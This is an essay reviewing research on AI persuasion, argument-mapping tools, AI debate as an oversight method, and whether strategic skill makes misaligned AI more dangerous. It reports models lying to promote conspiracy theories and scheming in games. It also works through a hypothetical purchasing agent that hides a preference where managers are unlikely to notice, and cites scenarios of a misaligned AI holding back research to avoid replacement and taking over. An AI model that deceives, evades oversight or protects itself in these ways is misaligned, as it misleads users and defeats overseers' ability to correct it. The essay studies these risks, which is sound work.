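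Newer models show the same pattern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, several of the same researchers compared models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the best human group disappeared.

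### Conversations with voters

Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than opinions about a presidential candidate. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

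The effect was about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. It was also large on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had fixed views on it. Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personality, and far less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

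*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect probably fades further, since in the contest with human persuaders the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading matters little if the conversation takes place in the last week of a campaign, but the campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Participants in these experiments were survey volunteers, and few people spend ten minutes debating a stranger's chatbot for nothing.

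### A record of what people think

Some tools collect the public's views to find common ground. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free discussion makes decisions legitimate. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) gives the experiment's sample as 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The group criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it.

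*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups ended up less divided than they started. The first drafts weighted minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised drafts gave those views more weight.

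This reward model would also be useful to a campaign, which could fix the policy in advance and use the model to predict which wording would win over undecided members, rather than to find a statement the whole group can accept. The Habermas Machine's developers used one model to write candidate texts and another to predict people's reactions, with the aim of finding agreement. Hackenburg's team used a similar combination to measure persuasion.

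Opinion-mapping platforms create a similar choice. On Polis, the most widely used one, people write short comments and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this with the Habermas Machine, because Polis shows the structure of a disagreement without reducing it to a single statement. Suppose a city uses it to discuss a new tram line:

| Comment | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree |
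|---|---|---|
| Work should start outside the shopping season | 84% | 79% |
| Drivers should pay for the line | 71% | 9% |
| The line mainly serves the new business park | 48% | 82% |

A mediator looks for the comment whose lower figure is highest, which is the one about the timing of the work, and starts there. The campaign against the tram looks for a complaint that divides the supporters, finds the one about the business park, and prints leaflets about it. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes work that uses language models to turn a large collection of Polis comments into a tree of positions and arguments. Such a tree would help the mediator understand why people object to the business park, but it would also give the campaign the text of its leaflet.

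The best-documented case of compromise comes from Taiwan, where the vTaiwan consultation used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on matters such as insurance and driver licensing, and the government drew on these points in its new rules. There is no comparable public case of a campaign using Polis data to target voters. The nearest precedent is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and sold targeting based on such data to American campaigns. This caused a scandal, but there is little evidence that the personality targeting changed many votes. A quiz also differs from a public consultation, where people expect others to read what they write. Publishing individual votes instead of totals for each group makes this kind of targeting easier.

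### What a mapper adds for a campaign

Campaigns already rank messages by their effect on belief. They show different advertisements to randomly chosen groups, show a control group none, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed the full archive of one American testing platform, which covered 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements worked modestly better than others, and common theories of persuasion predicted poorly which would do best. The researchers concluded that testing mainly helps campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

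A tool that maps arguments could give a campaign more messages to test. Suppose messages move voters by one point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. If the campaign always identifies the most persuasive message it tests, the best of five would move voters by about 1.6 points on average, and the best of 40 by about 2.1. But testing 40 messages as precisely as five takes eight times as many respondents, unless the campaign trusts simulated voters. A general chatbot can also write 40 messages in a minute, without a mapper.

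A mapper might also persuade better by choosing the right argument for each person, but the evidence for this is weak. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found some benefit from matching a message to the reader's ideology, but participants rated the messages' persuasiveness and said what they would donate, which doesn't show that they changed their minds. In a conversation, a chatbot may have little need for a map of a voter's likely concerns, because the voter can tell it what worries her.

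Human persuaders don't seem to gain much from better arguments either. In the contest with AI, 43 of the debaters came back and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

This weakens the empowerment argument where it concerns mappers, because persuaders can already get most of the advantage by telling a general chatbot to use facts. To go further, a campaign needs a record of which replies changed people's minds. An argument map doesn't contain that record, and a campaign can collect it without a map. Finnveden argues in an essay for Forethought that it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true. It is therefore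 easier for a developer with a survey panel to train a persuader than to train an honest mapper.

An argument-mapping tool probably helps a campaign most with planning. Before the campaign prints a leaflet, the tool can show which objections are common and which of the campaign's own claims lack support. This preparation matters less in two-way conversations, where the campaign can respond to objections as they come up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns now use AI to hold such conversations with voters by text.

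### Does a full map arm the audience?

Defenders of these tools reply that a list of every consideration also reaches the people the campaign wants to persuade. A voter who has seen the point about factories will notice when the campaign leaves it out. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that would flag persuasive but misleading sentences as people read. It would extract explicit and implied claims, as a mapper does, then compare them with the cited sources.

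Readers could use the help. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with less knowledgeable people and 5.4 points with more knowledgeable ones.

Cost is an obstacle to checking claims in private conversations. Forethought estimated that flagging claims in an hour's reading would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with better models. Thousands of readers can share that cost for a newspaper article, but a conversation with a campaign's chatbot has only one reader. Prices have probably fallen since the estimate, and the reader could save money by having the tool check only the most important claims.

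An experiment could test the reply directly. Researchers would have some people talk to a chatbot that argues accurately and others to one that misleads. They would give half of each group a map of the whole debate, then compare how far opinions moved. The figures below are invented.

| | Shift caused by the misleading chatbot | Shift caused by the accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 10 | 10 |
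| Map that improves judgement | 4 | 9 |
| Map that only makes people cautious | 6 | 6 |

Only the second row would support the reply. In the third row, the map makes people resist good arguments as much as bad ones. The researchers would also have to find out whether people open the map without being paid, since a campaign can send its message to voters who never asked for it.

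## Do AI reasoning aids favour truth over falsehood?

A map that improved judgement would be an asymmetric tool, one that helps people arguing for true claims more than people arguing for false ones. If AI reasoning aids were generally like this, the empowerment argument would be weaker, because a campaign built on falsehoods would gain less from them than its critics would.

The idea comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander called violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for whoever uses it, and he put rhetoric and documentaries in the same group. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and who recovered thanks to tobacco-funded research. If both sides are equally good at this, each wins about half the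 time, whoever is right. Alexander argued that logical debate is different because, when done properly, it can only prove things that are true. He admitted that it works slowly and wins only partial victories, but thought a small advantage could matter a great deal. Convincing 2% of voters would have changed the result of three of the previous four American presidential elections.

He says a proper debate requires that both people choose to take part, respect each other, stick to the subject and accept that they might be wrong, with no audience cheering them on. A voter's conversation with a campaign's chatbot fails most of these conditions, since nothing the voter says will change the campaign's position.

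Alexander also wrote as if the people who were right were also the people with good aims. An opposition campaign that asks an AI forecaster which advertisement will work best wants a true answer, and so does a hedge fund, so a tool that favours truth helps both. The asymmetry is therefore a much better reply to worries about persuasion than to worries about trading or military planning.

In a later essay, reposted by Play Podcasts, Alexander asked whether reason might sometimes favour falsehood. He had been reading Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that traditions can contain knowledge nobody can explain. One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples spend days preparing it, but the poison acts so slowly that a sceptic could skip several steps, feel fine and convince others that those steps were unnecessary.

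### Three advantages that truth might have

People who call a tool asymmetric may be claiming any of three things:

- True claims persuade more than false ones when someone argues equally hard for each.
- True claims are cheaper to support, because the evidence already exists and nobody has to invent it.
- Truth wins when both sides have the tool.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose a town's water is safe, and two campaigns argue over whether it is. The invented numbers in the table show how many points each campaign moves residents' opinions.

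| Situation | Campaign that is right | Campaign that is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work by hand | 3 claims × 2 points = 6 | 12 claims × 1 point = 12 | Falsehood gains 6 |
| Both use a chatbot | 10 claims × 2 points = 20 | 10 claims × 1 point = 10 | Truth gains 10 |
| Both also use it to find errors, but residents can't tell true claims from false | 8 surviving claims × 1 point = 8 | 4 surviving claims × 1 point = 4 | Truth gains 4 |

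In the first row, a true claim is twice as persuasive as a false one, but the campaign that is right loses because testing the water takes longer than inventing a leak. A chatbot makes both kinds of claim equally quick to produce, and residents read ten from each side. In the last row, true claims are no more persuasive than false ones and no quicker to produce. The campaign that is right still wins, because each campaign attacks the other's claims and false claims are easier to refute. But a resident who hears only from the campaign that is wrong never sees those attacks, and moves ten points in the wrong direction.

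### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposed comparing how good AI is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything. He cited one version of this comparison, the "web of lies" test from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, and said that models at the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things.

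Also in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with a language model could substantially reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the effect lasted. Many earlier attempts had largely failed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later versions of the experiment, facts and evidence were the main reason the conversations worked. The conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

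The model in that experiment argued only against the theories, so its success didn't show that AI favours truth over falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every condition except the one in the third row.

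| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, neither arguing for a conspiracy theory nor arguing against it had a consistent advantage. People who heard the case for a theory also rated the chatbot more favourably. With the first GPT-4o model, they judged its arguments stronger, found it more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards than did people whose theory it had challenged.

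Some results favoured the truth. When that same model argued against people's theory, 16% of them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it. So the misleading conversations slightly increased many people's belief, while the accurate ones led a smaller number to abandon the theory almost completely.

The instruction to use only accurate claims made a much larger difference. It reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. This was partly because GPT-4o failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. This is the best evidence that true claims are easier to support, but the advantage appeared only once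 the researchers had ruled out lying, because a model can otherwise invent a document as quickly as it can describe a real one.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had received the same instruction. It complied with only 21% of requests to promote a conspiracy theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people assigned to those conversations. The other three frontier models complied at least 88% of the time, and 41% to 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. Participants were much the same across models, so the advantage for truth came from how OpenAI had built GPT-5.2.

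#### When there is little evidence to give

Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracies just after a shocking event, when the lack of evidence should make this hard. They ran the tests within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, people who already suspected a conspiracy became about 7 points less sure of it after discussing it with the chatbot, compared with people who had chatted with it about something else. A static list of the known facts had a much smaller effect.

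After the attack on Trump, the model used fewer facts than it does with old conspiracy theories. It more often said that much was still unknown, asked people to reflect on their reasons, and told them to rely on credible sources. This is good advice, but it isn't specific to false theories, so in the first week of a real cover-up it might reduce belief in something true.

### What the listener can check

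Conspiracy theories are an awkward test because most are false, so arguing for the truth nearly always means arguing for the less exciting story. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two answers to choose from. People answered 30 of them, then discussed five with an adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

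In the first experiment, when people discussed a question they had been very unsure about, GPT-4.5 persuaded them 82% of the time with a false answer and 76% with a true one, a difference that could have been chance. True answers were more persuasive than false ones when people started out confident. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which were about questions people felt confident about, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People who are sure of an answer probably know something about the subject, so they can check the adviser's claims against what they know.

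Explanation also seems to favour true answers. In conversations where people never learned the correct answers, the adviser succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. When it gave an answer without reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. This partly supports Alexander, since true answers had an advantage only when the adviser had to argue for them.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The humans changed people's minds 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The smaller gap could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that most people find it hard to invent a convincing reason for a false claim about physics, particularly one they don't believe, while a language model can do it fluently. If so, AI may weaken an advantage that truth has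 had in arguments between people.

#### No ground truth

People can also protect themselves by learning which advisers to trust, but only if they find out who was right. In one experiment, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the person had given confidently.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
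|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| People never learned the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

An adviser with a bad record lost most of its influence when people received feedback, but the record made no clear difference when they didn't. People who ask a tool about treaties, or anything else without a checkable answer, get no such feedback. They would have to judge the tool by its arguments alone, on the questions they know least about.

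### Two AI advocates and a judge

If people can't check an AI adviser, a second AI might be able to do it for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for different answers while a human decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said experiments would have to determine whether this is true in a given setting.

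One of their examples shows why lying might be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so Bob asks Alice how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so to reach 170 Alice has to give a wrong figure for at least one half. Bob points to that half, they split it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Alice has to keep all her answers consistent, while Bob only has to follow the error. In theory, this lets a judge who can check only small steps settle questions far too large to check directly.

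Debate fails if the honest debater can't find the error in the opponent's argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so complicated that the opponent can only guess which part is false. If one of 1,000 plausible steps is false and the judge has time to check only one, an honest debater who guesses will expose the error 0.1% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the judge in the original proposal was supposed to be able to treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it, and obfuscated arguments undermine this.

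Some questions also don't break down into steps that a judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with choosing a restaurant or the better of two immigration policies. It warns that in the last two cases, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

#### How well judges do

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides on scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. In both experiments, a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

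| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Both teams also tested a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. With this adviser, human judges reached 78% accuracy in the science-fiction experiment. In the newer experiment, the adviser didn't improve judges' accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%.

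Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and present the one that a second model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when two models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised them. A campaign's chatbot is a single adviser, because no opponent is there to answer it.

The large gains in the science-fiction experiment depended a lot on its design. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge had some ground truth. Earlier debates about the same kind of stories, with only one or two turns, had not significantly improved accuracy. In a 2024 comparison by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

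The result from Carro and colleagues is closer to ordinary life because their judges had no verified quotations. The judges improved by 16 percentage points but still got about two in five questions wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted unequally, raised a group's accuracy from 46% to 65%. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 51% to 58%, could easily have been due to chance.

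#### When an opponent helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. One model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its answer, another could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

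Adding a critic helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken, treating the objection as one more opinion. Where the critic did help, the judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. One good objection was enough, as further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

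This suggests that showing a voter one independent criticism of what a chatbot has told her could be a simple way to help her. But she would then have to check the criticism. That was easy in the experiment, where a judge could run a program on a test case, but a voter has no similar way to test a tax policy.

### Misleading people with true facts

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when it had to use accurate claims. Most of what it said in favour of the theories was accurate even when it was allowed to lie. In the most accurate quarter of its conversations, belief rose by 11 or 12 points without the accuracy rule and by 5 points with it.

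In the dispute about the town's water, a campaign could truthfully say that the treatment works missed an inspection in 2019, that two engineers resigned last year, and that the company won't release their letters. A resident may conclude that the company is hiding something, and a fact-checker who checks each claim will find nothing wrong. An opponent could explain that the inspection was a week late and that both engineers retired, but only residents who listen to both sides would hear this.

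An AI debate can reach the right verdict while a debater uses its arguments to convey something about a second question that nobody is judging. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that a debater can do this and still win. It shades each estimate by too little to lose the debate, and the hints add up over many rounds. The paper proposes checking for bias that persists across rounds, which limits the tactic but makes more work for the judge. The result is theoretical, and it concerns what the arguments reveal rather than what listeners come to believe. But a debate about whether a tunnel will go over budget could plausibly be accurate on the costs while its choice of examples leads the audience to blame the unions.

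Corrections can undo a lot of the damage if people receive them. After the misleading conversations with the first GPT-4o model, another copy of it told people they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and the researchers made sure everyone saw it, whereas a real campaign would have no reason to send one.

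### Listeners who gain from loyalty

A reasoning aid helps only people who want the right answer. Suppose a woman's friends all say the water is poisoned. Her vote will almost certainly not decide anything, so she gains little from being right, and she would lose 20 times as much by contradicting her friends. Even if a perfect tool convinced her that the water is safe, she would still do better to repeat what her friends say. Alexander's rule against cheering audiences is meant to remove this sort of pressure.

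The conspiracy experiments give some reason for hope. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no reliable link between people's politics and how easily the models persuaded them. They also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When it had argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, perhaps because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

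But these people had chosen theories they were unsure about, and they talked to the chatbot alone. Someone whose friends treat a theory as a test of loyalty would risk their reputation by denying it. Group pressure can also work against the truth when loyalty isn't involved. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss their verdicts, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong adopted the correct one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

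## Does better forecasting and strategy make a misaligned AI more dangerous?

Campaigns, hedge funds and governments use forecasts for human aims, which other people can usually guess, but a misaligned AI could use them for goals that nobody chose. Any agent will do better at achieving its goals if it can predict how people will react, judge when to act and plan around anyone who might stop it. A deceptive AI without these skills would be no harder to deal with than the dishonest actors the world already copes with.

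The forum writer benwr argues in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* that humanity could permanently lose control when AI reaches a certain level of strategic capability, rather than of general intelligence. Benwr worries about agents that are better than the best groups of people at taking strategic action in their actual circumstances. An excellent planner confined to a simulation wouldn't count, because its plans couldn't affect anyone outside.

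Suppose an AI agent that orders supplies for a hospital has picked up an unwanted preference for one supplier. The agent gains 1 from favouring that supplier if nobody notices and loses 3 if a manager does, so it expects to gain only when the chance of detection is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Managers notice half of such orders on average, so an agent that can't tell which orders are more likely to be noticed never favours the supplier. But suppose the chance of detection is 20% for half the orders and 80% for the rest. An agent that can predict which is which will favour the supplier on the first half, and managers will miss four in five of those orders. Better forecasting lets the agent act on a preference it already had.

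An AI's poor judgement can also give people a useful warning. An agent that overrated its chances would misbehave early, and the managers could correct it. Managers with a good forecaster of their own could work out which orders they tend to miss and check those.

### Do more strategic models behave worse?

Deceiving someone on purpose requires understanding that they can believe something false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a burglar asks where an expensive object is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while the older text-davinci-003 failed to deceive even in simple situations. Most people would approve of lying to a burglar, so GPT-4's answers are evidence of skill at deception, not of a bad goal.

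Games provide more evidence. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025) had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. Pham (*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, 2025) tested four models in two games, with and without instructions to scheme. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes agents that bid against each other. Milkowski (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among the other players.

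| Experiment | What the models did | Whether deception paid |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Made promises, schemed and betrayed allies without special training | Lies won over a small model more often than reasoned argument did |
| Pham | All four deceived rather than confess in one game, without instructions to scheme | Models that chose to scheme in the other game succeeded at least 95% of the time |
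| *Evolving Deception* | Reasoning models told much denser lies | They won only 12–20% of the time |
| Milkowski | Impostors mostly gave evasive answers instead of lying outright | Rarely |

These games reward deception, as did the simulated nuclear crises in which models tried to mislead each other, so a model that lies in one may just be playing well. The bidding experiment is more informative about strategy. The strongest models without extended reasoning won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they lied more but won 66% of the time. A better strategist might therefore lie less often and more selectively, like the purchasing agent, in which case counting its lies would underestimate the danger.

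Model size is a rough proxy for strategic skill, and it doesn't affect all bad behaviour in the same way. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collected earlier results and found that larger models tend to flatter users more but are better calibrated. Some ways of evading oversight appear mainly in larger models, although one kind of undetected deception became rarer as models got larger.

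Canale also measured how the amount of training needed to correct a fault changes with a model's size, *N*, treating it as proportional to *N*^α. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models expressed, and 0.89 for flattery. A model ten times as large would need about 11% less training to correct false answers, three times as much for risky attitudes and nearly eight times as much for flattery. The estimate for flattery was too uncertain to show whether the training needed grows more slowly than the model does. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

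None of these experiments varied a model's strategic skill while holding its goals fixed, which would be the direct test. They support the claim that strategic skill makes unwanted goals more dangerous, but they don't show that it creates such goals.

### A product that people use and a model that acts

Strategic skill is most dangerous when it is in the weights of a model that also acts, because the model can use it in every job it does. For example, a general model trained to forecast can use that skill when it writes code and manages other agents. A forecasting product, by contrast, only gives a probability to a person, who decides what to do.

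The separation is incomplete. An agent with internet access and a budget could buy a forecast for $8, as Alexander did. Developers can also improve a model's strategy without training it, so a developer who leaves strategy out of training can't be sure that nobody will add it later. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a small Diplomacy model to encourage attack, and its wins rose from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10.

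Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for two decades, called AI strategic competence a "double-edged blade" in a 2025 post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Such competence could help people think strategically and keep AI systems from making disastrous mistakes, but it could also make a hostile system more effective. Dai thought that improving human strategy was more reliably good, but saw no obvious way to do it.

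One reply is to build tools for groups of people instead of putting the competence into AI systems. Forethought has sketched some, including one that would answer any question about the future with a probability as good as a superforecaster's, as easily as a web search. Another would let people explore the likely results of a decision through detailed scenarios. A city council could use it to see how a flood plan would hold up over several bad winters.

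Such tools could also make people harder to outmanoeuvre. A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out that an agent must be more capable to count as strategically superhuman if people have strong AI tools. This is the best argument for the tools, but it depends on how they work. If the council's planner runs on a model that excels at strategy, its developer can deploy the same model as an agent the next day. A tool that mostly organises the council's own knowledge, or makes its members argue through the options, adds less to what AI systems can do alone.

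### Wei Dai's plan for a pause

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Dai proposed deliberately making AI better at strategy. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one. An AI that was good enough at strategy might recognise that this was too dangerous, because neither it nor anyone else understood alignment or philosophy well enough. It could then help people arrange a worldwide pause.

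Others had suggested that AI systems should refuse to do capabilities research. Dai objected that the systems may not be competent enough to see why they should refuse (many human researchers don't see why either), and that a company can treat refusal as a fault and train it away. Under his plan, the systems would instead keep working with people and try to persuade them.

Dai had hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but came to think that strategy might be much easier to improve. Both provide little feedback from reality, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and developers can build up to it from simpler kinds of planning. An AI that is poor at philosophy but good at strategy could still recognise that it might be missing philosophical dangers, and so recommend stopping.

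Dai warned that the plan would backfire if the AI systems were misaligned, because better strategy would help them take over. He meant it for people who are fairly confident about systems near human level and worried about what follows. Suppose that better strategy lowers the risk of disaster by *B* percentage points if the systems are aligned and raises it by *H* if they aren't. The plan reduces the risk overall only if

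chance that the systems are aligned > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 8 and *H* is 20, that chance has to be above 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show how confident someone would have to be when the harm is larger than the benefit.

#### Would competent AI systems get a pause?

Commenters doubted that lack of insight was the obstacle. One said many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world to stop it. AI systems will eventually have more influence than these people, but the commenter expected that when such systems managed to refuse to build it, it would mostly be because they had taken over. OpenAI's conduct supports the point about coordination, since its chief scientist called for a slowdown while the company kept its target for an automated researcher.

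The same commenter worried that companies might train their systems to underestimate the danger of more capable AI. This would defeat the plan, because the systems could be excellent at strategy on every subject except the one Dai cares about.

A request for a pause also wouldn't prove that an AI is aligned. Another commenter cited *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a misaligned system holds back research that could be used to replace it, until it can make its successor loyal to itself. A misaligned system with good judgement might therefore ask for much the same pause as an aligned one.

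One commenter expected strategic competence to improve along with general capability, whatever anyone did. In Diplomacy, models' scores correlated with a general ranking of chatbots at 0.65. The commenter thought that shared, trustworthy reasoning would take deliberate work on testing, auditing and institutions. If rival governments had AI advisers they rightly trusted, and each could check how the others' advisers reasoned, they could learn together whether rapid self-improvement was dangerous. If it was, each would know that its rivals had received the same warning, which might help them agree to stop. If this is right, a project to make AI more strategic would do little good or harm, and the same effort would be more useful if it went into ways to check AI advice.

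### An adviser twice as good as people

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) argued that an AI adviser roughly twice as good as the best human intellectuals could also be safer to take advice from. People already rely on pundits and consultants with serious biases, so a more honest adviser with better judgement would leave them better off. It should also be at least as good as human experts at spotting dangers in later AI systems. Gooen would build that adviser first and use its advice to help decide what to do next. He thought an adviser a hundred times as good might not be safe, especially if developers reached that level quickly.

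There is no agreed scale for "twice as good", and developers might not stay at that level for long. Going from twice as good to 100 times as good takes about 5.6 doublings. If advice improved as fast as the time horizons METR measures, which double about every 3.6 months, that would take about 20 months. Advice may well improve more slowly, because it is harder to check than code.

An average can also hide the error that matters most. Suppose an AI adviser beats the best human on 99 questions out of 100, but gives misleading advice on whether people should let AI systems run more of their affairs. It would pass a test of average quality, but following its advice on that one question could be a disaster.

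A commenter on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* feared that strategic ability would be the last step towards an AI that could take over the world, and suggested more passive advisers that would judge what is known, as academia does now. Gooen thought the idea of a single last step was too simple. He expected strategic thinking to improve in pieces, each with limited effects, and guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective a year.

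He agreed that the adviser needs little power to act. It could be slow and cost perhaps $10 an hour. These limits wouldn't matter to a ministry writing a five-year plan, but would make the adviser much less useful to an agent that has to respond within seconds. The limits protect people only while the developer keeps them in place.

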